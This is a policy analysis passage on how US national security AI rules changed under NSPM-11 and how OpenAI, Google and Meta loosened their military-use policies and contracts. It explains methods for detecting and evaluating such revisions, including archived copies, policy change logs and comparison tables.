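Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 rescinded Biden's memorandum along with guidance that almost certainly includes the framework. Trump did not name the framework, but Biden's staff wrote it to carry out a section of the old memorandum. The White House gave the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue a new policy on governing AI in these systems, but it set no interim rules. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

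Trump kept some limits on national security agencies' AI. They may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Their use of AI must respect constitutional protections and privacy law, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting these obligations. Agencies must also test their systems and make sure they are reliable and controllable.

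This table follows the nine bans from one document to the next.

| Use of AI | October 2024 framework | June 2026 memorandum | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking people solely for exercising their rights | Banned | Bans unauthorized or unlawful surveillance | Unclear |
| Suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer | Banned if unlawful | Bans censoring free speech; no mention of lawyers | Tighter on speech |
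| Disadvantaging people by race, sex, religion or similar traits | Banned if unlawful | General duty to follow the law | Unchanged |
| Inferring a person's emotions | Banned, with exceptions | Not mentioned | Looser |
| Inferring religion, race or politics from biometrics alone | Banned | Not mentioned | Looser |
| Estimating casualties before a strike | Banned without rigorous testing and trained oversight | General duties on testing and accountability | Looser |
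| Making final decisions on immigration status | Banned | Not mentioned | Looser |
| Issuing intelligence reports based only on AI | Banned without a warning to readers | Not mentioned | Looser |
| Removing the human from nuclear decisions | Banned | Not mentioned | Looser |

Six of the nine bans became looser. But the marks compare only these two documents, and other laws or policies may still forbid a use that the memorandum leaves out. The new governance policy or the memorandum's classified annex could also restore some bans, though the public might never see those in the annex.

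Among the limits that survived, the ban on unlawful surveillance does little to address concerns about surveillance that current law permits, such as analysis of personal data the government has bought. The privacy provision refers to "American citizens", whereas the framework's bans protected any "individual". But the speech provision is stricter than Biden's because it omits the qualifier "unlawfully".

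Trump's memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" has the capability to disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, to prevent its use, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the text refers to capability, a vendor's promise never to switch a model off would probably not be enough. An agency might have to run its own copy on servers that the vendor cannot reach.

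The provision has a sound military reason, since a unit that relies on a model to track incoming drones can't have it withdrawn mid-operation because of a dispute over terms. But it would take away an AI company's main means of enforcing any limits that survive the "any lawful use" clause. It could also slow safety repairs, because a company that found a dangerous fault in a deployed model would need approval before making a material change.

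Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring flagged this provision for its clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The provision also covers subcontractors, so a company could lose defense work it does through a larger contractor. The memorandum came three months after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's own limits. Agency heads can make exceptions lasting up to a year and must report them to the White House within 30 days. Unlike the framework, the memorandum does not require anyone to publish the number of exceptions.

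### Whether Pentagon projects follow the department's guidelines

A guideline may have little effect on the projects it is meant to govern, even if nobody has repealed it. GAO's October 2026 report (GAO-27-107837) provides some rare evidence on this. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for a review in its report on the fiscal 2025 defense bill.

In a May 2021 memo, the deputy secretary set out six tenets of responsible AI, which call for measures such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. GAO examined how the department applies them. It surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. The ten were the five main military services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

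The sample was small and not random. Officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, so GAO warned that its results cannot show how common a problem is across the department. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), so the answers predate Hegseth's memo and cannot measure the memo's effect.

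All ten respondents had taken at least one step toward the tenet on governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Results were weaker for the projects themselves. Six respondents had identified risks in using their system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment.

EconoTimes reports that four of the ten projects reported having no requirements (the written list of what a system must do) that matched the tenets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the requirements were not aligned with the tenets, which could also mean that they conflicted. On either account, the documents that guide a project's engineers did not incorporate the tenets. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the result.

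The office that promotes the tenets had little capacity to help. It had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, and CDAO officials told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The council that coordinates across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon said coordination would have helped with problems they ran into during that gap. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished, according to CDAO records.

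This neglect began before Hegseth's memo, and the council seems to have lapsed around the end of the Biden administration, so the strategy is not to blame for all of it. Part of the problem is that the tenets are not a department instruction. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the office's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email, but that didn't bind it, since GAO can't compel an agency to act. NPR reported that the Pentagon had done neither by October 22 and didn't answer when asked when it would. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on coordinating AI work and on the AI workforce.

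### Is the law enough of a limit?

The administration argues that the Constitution, statutes and the law of war already limit what the military can do, and that an elected president and the chain of command should decide the rest. In his memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption, and warns that competitors are deploying AI with little regard for human oversight. On this view, delay leads to deaths because troops lack tools that could protect them and civilians lose the benefit of more precise strikes. Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend.

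Outside reaction to the memorandum was mixed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* (2026) welcomed its call for updated military AI policies and more technical staff. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, found both strengths and gaps and suggested what Congress should do next. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) was harsher and accused the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

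The argument about delay would be stronger with an example, but neither Hegseth's memo nor Trump's names an operation that the 2024 limits held up. The framework also let an agency waive a safeguard that would be an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The Pentagon itself argued in its 2022 plan for responsible AI that safeguards speed adoption, because troops hesitate to use systems they don't trust.

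The argument about law answers the concern about discrimination well, because the 2024 ban covered only discrimination that was already illegal. It is much weaker for the bans that covered lawful conduct. No general US statute requires the military to test an AI model before using it to estimate casualties, or to warn readers that an intelligence report came only from AI. The law of war does require commanders to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, but military lawyers might disagree about whether relying on an untested model breaks that rule, and the Pentagon rarely publishes their advice.

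## Finding a revision and testing the reason given: OpenAI in 2024 and Google in 2025

Pentagon directives are dated, and a new version lists the one it cancels. Companies usually overwrite a web page, so a reader judging a company's revision first has to find the old text, date the change and work out what the company told the public about it.

### Finding a change that nobody announced

Archived copies are the best evidence of a revision. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages, which a reader can find by entering the page's address. The change happened between the date of the last copy with the old wording and the date of the first copy with the new wording. That gap may be hours for a popular page and months for an obscure one, so anyone who expects a page to matter can ask the site to save a copy now. In February 2025 the Washington Post used an archived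 copy to show what Google had removed from its principles, according to Shacknews' *Google removes pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*.

Some companies log changes to their policies, and the log at the foot of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021. In the entry for January 10, 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", without mentioning that a ban on military use was removed that day. A log like this is most useful as a list of dates to look up in an archive. It can also show which earlier documents contained a rule. OpenAI merged two older policies into one in February 2023, so anyone tracing a clause further back needs both.

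The log has since become more informative. OpenAI mentioned national security in the entry for October 21, 2026, which it posted 30 days before the changes took effect. OpenAI's separate notice, *We're updating our Usage Policies*, also lists the national security rules among the changes.

Several projects track changes to companies' terms. Open Terms Archive records successive versions, and volunteers write short memos on the important changes. Bai's memo on the edit of January 10, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (2024), describes the new rules for custom chatbots in detail and explains that OpenAI rephrased its existing restrictions and added examples. It does not mention the military wording. Such a change is easy to miss because comparison software flags nearly every line when a company reorganizes a whole page. It is quicker to search both versions for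 words such as "military", "war", "weapon" and "surveillance" and see which have disappeared.

Commercial trackers offer stronger proof of what a page contained on a given day. ConductAtlas stores each copy with the time of capture and a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the copy. But its summaries need checking. In *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks*, based on a copy of Google's principles from September 24, 2026, it paraphrases one line as a promise to deploy AI "only where" the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. Google's sentence doesn't include "only", so it describes an aim and doesn't clearly rule anything out.

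Most people learned of both changes from the press, which is good at noticing revisions but less reliable on the details. Futurism, for instance, dated OpenAI's deletion to the summer of 2024, about half a year late. News stories also change after publication. News Sniffer, a site that stores successive versions of articles, has seven versions of the BBC's *Google lifts its ban on using AI for weapons*. Archived copies are a better source for the exact wording of a revision.

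### What kind of announcement it was

The way an organization discloses a change affects what a reader should check next.

| Type of announcement | What the organization tells the public | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced edit | Nothing about the change | An older copy of the text | The Pentagon's removal of its directive's expiry clause, 2017 |
| Edit described as a clarification | Only the wording changed | Whether the new text permits anything the old one forbade | OpenAI's usage policy, 2024 |
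| Change published with reasons | Why it made the change | Whether the reasons account for each deletion | Google's AI principles, 2025 |
| Formal reissue | A new version replaces the old one | Every clause, since a press release covers only some | Directive 3000.09, 2023 |
| Disclosure by a customer or court | Nothing; someone else reveals the terms | Whether the public page still matches the real terms | Hegseth's "any lawful use" memo, 2026 |

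Revisions that a customer or court discloses are the hardest to search for, because they may exist only in a contract. Hegseth's memo showed outsiders what terms the Pentagon would demand, regardless of what vendors promised on their public pages.

One revision can belong to two types. OpenAI logged its 2024 rewrite as a clarification, but the rewrite also contained an unannounced edit, the deletion of the military ban. Google published reasons for its new principles without mentioning that it had removed a list of banned uses. Both announcements were accurate but incomplete. Such edits are easy to miss because readers may assume that an announcement covers the important changes.

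### OpenAI's edit of January 10, 2024

OpenAI's old usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* quotes the relevant parts of both versions.

| Subject | Until January 10, 2024 | From January 10, 2024 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | No using the service "to harm yourself or others" | Unclear |
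| Weapons | No "weapons development" | No using it to "develop or use weapons" | Tighter |
| Armed forces | No "military and warfare" | Not mentioned | Looser |

In its 2024 revision, OpenAI kept its ban on developing weapons and extended it to using them. It removed the rule that kept the company out of all other military work, including logistics, intelligence analysis and battle planning.

The edit also mattered to paying customers. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) incorporated the usage policies, so a change to the public page could change what business customers were allowed to do, even without a new contract.

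The Intercept reported the deletion two days later. It had already reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban as the Pentagon's interest grew. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* then showed screenshots of the two versions so that readers could compare them.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the revision. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, because ordinary users could now build their own chatbots with its tools. In a later email, Felix said OpenAI also wanted to pursue some national security uses that fitted its mission, and cited its work on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

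### Do OpenAI's reasons hold up?

Four questions help to test a stated reason. Does it explain the deletion, or only the wider rewrite of the document? Would a narrower edit have met the same need? Did the organization give the reason before anyone asked? Is the organization's later conduct consistent with the reason?

OpenAI's stated reason, readability, fails the first question. The ban on "military and warfare" was already plain, and the replacement was less clear about which military uses it covered. When The Intercept asked whether the new rule against harm covered all military use, Felix declined to say, but said that OpenAI barred anyone, including the military, from using its technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new version emphasized flexibility and compliance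 with the law. Much of what armies do is lawful, so a user who complies with the law may still do much that the old text prohibited.

The national security reason is stronger. In 2023, while the ban still stood, DARPA announced its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build tools that secure open-source software. An OpenAI spokesperson told Army Technology that it was unclear whether the old policy allowed such work. The wording gives that claim some support, because the policy listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, and patching software carries no such risk. In remarks to CNBC carried by NBC San Diego, OpenAI vice president Anna Makanju described the old rule as "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" work and said many people thought it ruled out uses they approved of.

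But OpenAI could have solved that problem by adding one sentence to exempt defensive cybersecurity and medical projects. Instead, it removed the whole phrase, which opened the way to unrelated military work. By Makanju's own description, the old text was close to a total ban and the new text was not, so the edit weakened the policy, although OpenAI described it in its log as making the policy clearer.

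The timing also counts against OpenAI, because the public got the more convincing reason only after journalists had found the deletion. The log entry contains no reference to national security. Makanju discussed the Pentagon projects on January 16, six days after the edit, in a Davos interview for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). The projects included early talks about preventing suicide among veterans. The same day, The Intercept added a statement from OpenAI about military uses to its story.

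### OpenAI's defense work later in 2024

OpenAI gave cybersecurity and veterans' health as examples in January, but its defense work soon went beyond them. By October, Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) reported that the company was seeking customers across the national security establishment. It had also hired Dane Stuckey, a security executive, from Palantir, a data company with large military contracts. Fortune acknowledged that one hire proves little by itself.

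The clearest evidence is the partnership on defenses against hostile drones that OpenAI and the drone maker Anduril announced on December 4, 2024. They planned to use AI to help troops detect, assess and respond to attacks from the air. The old policy would almost certainly have ruled this out, since shooting down enemy drones is warfare. Under the new policy, the answer depends on what counts as using a weapon. OpenAI said the work complied with its policy and did not involve building systems designed to harm people. That is plausible if the target is always an uncrewed drone, but harder to accept if "weapon" includes the interceptor that destroys the drone, because software that spots and assesses the target is then part of how the weapon works. The Washington Post reported that some employees questioned the deal in internal discussions.

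Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who studies military technology, had predicted this kind of move in January. She told The Intercept that changing "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room for OpenAI to support operational infrastructure, as long as the work wasn't counted as developing a weapon. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to separate a weapon from the command systems around it. The Anduril deal shows that the new text was loose enough to allow such work within eleven months, but not that OpenAI planned it when it made the edit.

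There is still a good case for replacing the old ban, which covered clerical paperwork as well as air strikes. The Intercept found signs that US military personnel were already using custom ChatGPT bots to speed up paperwork, and OpenAI would not commit to enforcing the rule. A company that tolerates harmless violations of a broad ban will find it harder to act on serious ones, so a narrower rule that is enforced could protect people better. Drone defense can also save the lives of troops and civilians. These reasons support a narrower ban, but they don't support leaving the public to learn of the change from a news site or using a word as loose as "harm" without explaining which military uses it covers.

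### Project Maven and Google's 2018 list

Google's weapons pledge grew out of a protest by its staff. The company was supplying AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the next month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google decided not to renew the contract.

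On June 7, 2018 Pichai published a set of principles on Google's blog. Seven were general objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias. Below them was a list of four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, with an exception where Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly help others do so
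- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google's list of prohibited uses never banned military work as such, so it was narrower than OpenAI's later rule.

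It is unclear whether the list would have banned Project Maven. If the program's main purpose was to analyze video, it fell outside the weapons clause, and a human analyst made decisions between the software's output and any strike. If its purpose was to help weapons find targets, which is roughly how the news agency AFP described it in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), it arguably did "directly facilitate" injury. Google wrote the list in response to Maven but did not publicly apply it to the project. Employees had wanted a rule against work like Maven, but the list left Google to judge whether such work was allowed.

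Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern the company's business decisions, but also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn". A later version of Google's *AI Principles*, in force in 2024 and preserved as a PDF, ended its list of banned uses with a warning that "this list may evolve". Such lines reserve a company's right to change its restrictions, and Google used that right.

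### The removal on February 4, 2025

Google replaced the principles on February 4, 2025, removing the section on applications it would not pursue. TechCrunch's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* reports that Bloomberg noticed the change first and that the section had still been online the week before. Google answered questions from TechCrunch and AFP by pointing to a new blog post.

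Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote that post. Its title, *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*, does not indicate a change of policy, and the passage on the principles comes after sections on an annual report and a safety framework. Hassabis and Manyika announced that Google was updating its principles to focus on three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. They did not mention weapons, surveillance or the old list anywhere in the post.

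Google also put a one-line note at the top of Pichai's 2018 post to announce "updates" and direct readers to the current page. The post still lists the four banned uses in full, so someone who finds it through a search engine could easily conclude that they still apply with minor changes.

Three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, complained about the omission in a letter of February 19, 2025, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025). They asked Pichai to explain the decision and to answer six other questions by March 7. Three of these asked whether Google was now doing what a deleted clause had prohibited, for example whether it was developing or had deployed anything "that could be considered a weapon". Asking whether a product exists is a good way to question a revision, because it is harder for a company to respond with only a statement of its values.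 The senators also asked whether Google would consult workers, experts and affected communities before any work that conflicted with the 2018 list.

### What Google's new principles still require

Google published the revised text as a new PDF of its *AI Principles* and on a web page, *Our AI Principles*, which had essentially the same wording in December 2025. The table compares the revised text with the old principles.

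| Subject | Old principles | Principles since February 2025 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of overall harm | Go ahead "only where" benefits substantially outweigh risks | Develop and deploy AI "where" they do | Looser |
| Weapons | Will not design or deploy | Not mentioned | Looser |
| Surveillance that violates international norms | Will not design or deploy | Not mentioned | Looser |
| International law and human rights | Will not build technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" them | Looser |
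| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" | Unclear |
| Testing and monitoring | "In appropriate cases" | "Rigorous", with no such qualifier | Tighter |

The new principles still require Google to weigh benefits against risks, test and monitor its systems, and keep people in an oversight role. Hassabis and Manyika went a little further than the principles in their post, writing that Google's work would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights. They also wrote that Google would consider whether a job needs custom development or only widely available technology, a factor that Pichai's 2018 post had also listed. That factor could matter because building a custom targeting system for an army is a deeper involvement than selling it a widely available chatbot.

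The new text doesn't name any military product that Google promises to refuse, and a lawful weapon could pass every test in it. The company also decides what counts as a benefit, how much risk is foreseeable and how much oversight is appropriate, and it need not publish the result. Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that Google had not explained how its products would "align with" human rights. Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* reports that the publication asked Google whether it would place any limits on national security uses of its AI and got no answer.

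### Do Google's reasons hold up?

Hassabis and Manyika gave three main reasons. They said AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks. They also argued that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI, with companies and governments working together on technology that "supports national security".

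The first reason has some force, since it is hard to identify the main purpose of a product with many uses. But the 2018 clause already allowed for this, because it covered only technologies whose principal purpose or implementation was to injure people. Google could have sold the Pentagon a general-purpose model for most tasks without revising the list. The clause would have been an obstacle only for a system used mainly to hurt people, which is the case it was written for.

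The common frameworks are a weak reason for the deletion. Google's example, the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, is a method for identifying and reducing risks. It doesn't specify which products a company should refuse, so adopting it doesn't replace the deleted list.

Only the argument about democracies bears directly on weapons, and Hassabis and Manyika left out the step that connects the two. The 2018 principles already allowed Google to support national security, as Pichai's list of permitted military work showed. To justify the change, they needed to argue that democracies should have AI weapons and that Google should help to build them. Many people hold that view, and they can argue that the United States and its allies need good AI weapons if their opponents have them, and that a company that abstains may leave the work to less careful rivals. Semafor's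 *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects* had observed a year earlier that Silicon Valley had changed its mind about working with the Pentagon. During 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all changed their policies to let US defense and intelligence agencies use their models, according to Computer Weekly. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* groups Google's decision with theirs. By 2025 Google's refusal to work on weapons no longer kept AI out of military hands, if it ever had.

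This is a reasonable argument for dropping the weapons clause, but not the surveillance clause, which covered only surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. A company that wants democracies to lead because they respect human rights has no obvious need to drop a promise not to violate those norms, and Google's post doesn't explain why it did. A year later, Google (2026) gave only a general account, writing that the update reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks". On the four questions, Google does better than OpenAI only on timing, because it published its reasons on the same day as the change. Those reasons support an update but explain only part of what Google deleted, and a narrower edit could have kept the surveillance clause.

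### How Google's staff reacted

The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some employees of Google and its parent company, objected the same day. Its president, the software engineer Parul Koul, complained in *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025) that the company had acted "without input from its employees or the broader public". Futurism reported that Margaret Mitchell, who once led Google's ethical AI team, had told Bloomberg that the deletion erased the work of many people at the company and meant Google would probably now deploy technology that can kill people.

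Employees also lost a practical tool for objecting to projects. Human Rights Watch was unsure how closely Google had followed the old principles, but noted that workers could at least cite them. In September 2022, workers and Palestinian activists used the principles to argue against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google replied that the contract was for everyday government work and was not directed at highly sensitive or classified tasks. Citing the principles did not end the contract, but it pushed Google to state publicly what the contract was for.

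The response in 2025 was much smaller than in 2018. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Computer Weekly that Google evidently felt able to make the change without a significant backlash. Some opposition continued inside the company. In April 2026 hundreds of its AI researchers signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to organizers quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The letter warned that AI systems can centralize power and make mistakes. By then Google's staff again had no written rule to cite, as had been the case with Project Maven in 2018.

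## Reading the exceptions and contracts behind a public policy

Archived copies of a company's public policy page may not show the rules that bind a military user. Without editing the page, a company can exempt named customers from a ban, write a separate policy for governments, let a cloud company or defense contractor resell its model, or sign a contract that overrides the policy.

### A named exception: Meta's Llama models

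Anyone can download Meta's Llama models after accepting a license. The Llama 3.2 license makes an acceptable use policy part of the agreement, so a user who breaks the policy breaks a contract. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits using the model, or letting others use it, for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", among other things.

In November 2024 Meta opened Llama to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was adapting it for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg did not mention Llama's ban on military use.

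NDTV reported Meta's move as an exception to its policy, while Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, wrote that it appeared to contravene the policy. NDTV's account is closer to the legal position, because a licensor can give some users extra permission, but the exception still weakened the policy.

Meta left the ban in place for everyone else. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025*, as listed in ScanCode LicenseDB, repeats the prohibition and adds references to US laws on chemical and biological weapons. The Llama 3 version was still on Meta's site in August 2026. Someone who compared only the two policies would conclude that the rule had tightened slightly.

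Meanwhile, Meta extended the exception in late 2024 to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, announced its extension to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and European Union institutions, and wrote that Meta would consider more countries in consultation with the US government. The published list may not be complete, since Meta, in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, invites government agencies and their partners to ask about prohibited uses and promises to consider each request case by case.

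In both announcements, Meta calls on countries to use AI ethically and in accordance with international law. This repeats duties the countries already have and adds no limit of Meta's own. Neither announcement makes clear whether exempted users must still obey the policy's separate ban on "guns and illegal weapons (including weapon development)". Meta would struggle to enforce that ban anyway, because it can't see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model produces.

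Meta had reasonable grounds for an exception. A ban on everything "military" covers repair manuals, and an agency that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send secret data to an outside company. But Meta could have listed the exempt customers in the policy. Because it didn't, readers have to search the company's news posts and help pages for words such as "defense", "allies" and "national security".

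### Separate policies and resale

Some companies write separate rules for governments, as Anthropic has done for some of its customers. These rules may be on a support page that the main policy doesn't link to. If the main policy lets the company agree to other terms with selected customers, that is a good sign that separate rules exist.

When another company resells access to an AI model, the military user may never accept the developer's terms. According to TechRadar, the Pentagon had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service under different policies, apparently while OpenAI still banned military use. Someone who read only OpenAI's policy page would not have known this.

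The military can also get an AI model through a defense contractor. Claude, for example, runs on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that in such cases a commercial agreement between the developer and the contractor may govern how troops use the model, and the developer's own contract with the Pentagon may not settle the question. Readers therefore first need to find out which company signed with the military.

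The Pentagon also runs its own portal, GenAI.mil, where personnel can use several companies' chatbots. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that when OpenAI negotiated to join, the Pentagon asked to use ChatGPT for "all lawful uses", and the company spent months considering whether its employees would accept this. OpenAI announced the deal in February 2026. Officials did not announce the integration until August 31, when ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

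### The July 2025 awards

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies were to develop AI agents for national security missions, though the Pentagon did not specify which missions, according to Albon (2025) in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

Tillipman writes that Anthropic's award was an "other transaction" agreement, and reports suggest that the others were too. Such agreements fall outside the main federal purchasing rules, which supply standard clauses and a procedure for disputes. The vendor therefore gets only the protections it negotiates, and a reader can't assume that any of the standard rules apply.

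The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) revealed much more in September 2026. The news site had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. All four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Planned applications ranged from logistics to "warfighting".

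The companies were also to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, join simulated exercises and forecast the risks of their own future models. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that letting companies report on the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, argued that the records cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits, because they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" long before they announced red lines on autonomous weapons. This evidence is thin, since the contracts list autonomous systems as one area for refining models, alongside intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, and the term can cover a supply truck as well as a weapon. The records do show that the companies were advising the military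 as well as selling it software, though their 2025 announcements had barely mentioned the advising.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

On February 27, 2026, hours after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI also published some of the contract's clauses and, on March 2, an amendment. The table shows whether each limit, as published, would survive if the law and the Pentagon's own policies disappeared.

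| Clause | Effect | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Use "for all lawful purposes" | Permits whatever the law permits | Existing law |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where a rule "requires human control" | Applies only if another rule already requires human control | Existing law and Pentagon policy |
| No taking over of high-stakes decisions that need human approval | Applies only if another rule already requires approval | Existing law and Pentagon policy |
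| Testing of AI in weapons under the directive of January 2023 | Repeats the directive, and might hold the Pentagon to that version | Pentagon policy |
| Private information: obey surveillance law, no "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons | Repeats the law | Existing law |
| Domestic policing only as the law allows | Repeats the law | Existing law |
| No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons (added March 2) | Depends on the meaning of "consistent with applicable laws" | Unclear |
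| That limit covers personal data bought commercially (added March 2) | Rules out a lawful practice | OpenAI |

OpenAI's public promise and its contract differ most on autonomous weapons. The red line has no exceptions, but the contract clause applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require human control, since it lets senior officials approve weapons that select their own targets. A rule requiring human control over conventional weapons is hard to find, and if none exists, the clause prohibits nothing for those weapons.

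### Does the contract freeze the law?

OpenAI says the present standards would still apply if the Pentagon loosened its own rules, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026) concluded in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published contract wording does not freeze the law. US courts normally read a reference to applicable law as the law in force when the parties carry out the contract. Parties who want to fix the law as of a certain date include an express "freezing clause", and the published text contains none. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI similarly told them that, apart from obeying the law, the Pentagon need only follow its own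 policy, which it can change whenever it wants.

The argument from the wording is stronger than the court cases that Howard and Versweyveld cite. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a couple lost their lifetime rail passes because Congress had since outlawed free travel, which shows that a new prohibition can defeat an old contract. Critics of OpenAI's deal instead fear that new rules will permit more. As a customer, the Pentagon could promise to stay within limits stricter than the law, but the published clauses contain no clear promise of that kind.

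The best evidence for OpenAI's reading is the sentence on testing, which cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023. Howard and Versweyveld treat the sentence as a mere statement of fact. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that it includes the word "must" and that a date would be pointless unless it fixed which version applies. If the update to the directive that President Trump ordered in June 2026 requires less testing, it will show whether this argument holds. Even on OpenAI's reading, the sentence preserves only the testing rules, not the senior review.

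### The surveillance amendment

The first version of the contract left a gap on surveillance, because a ban on unlawful monitoring would not cover the analysis of lawfully bought data. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that US agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers, and that using AI to analyze huge amounts of it could amount to mass surveillance.

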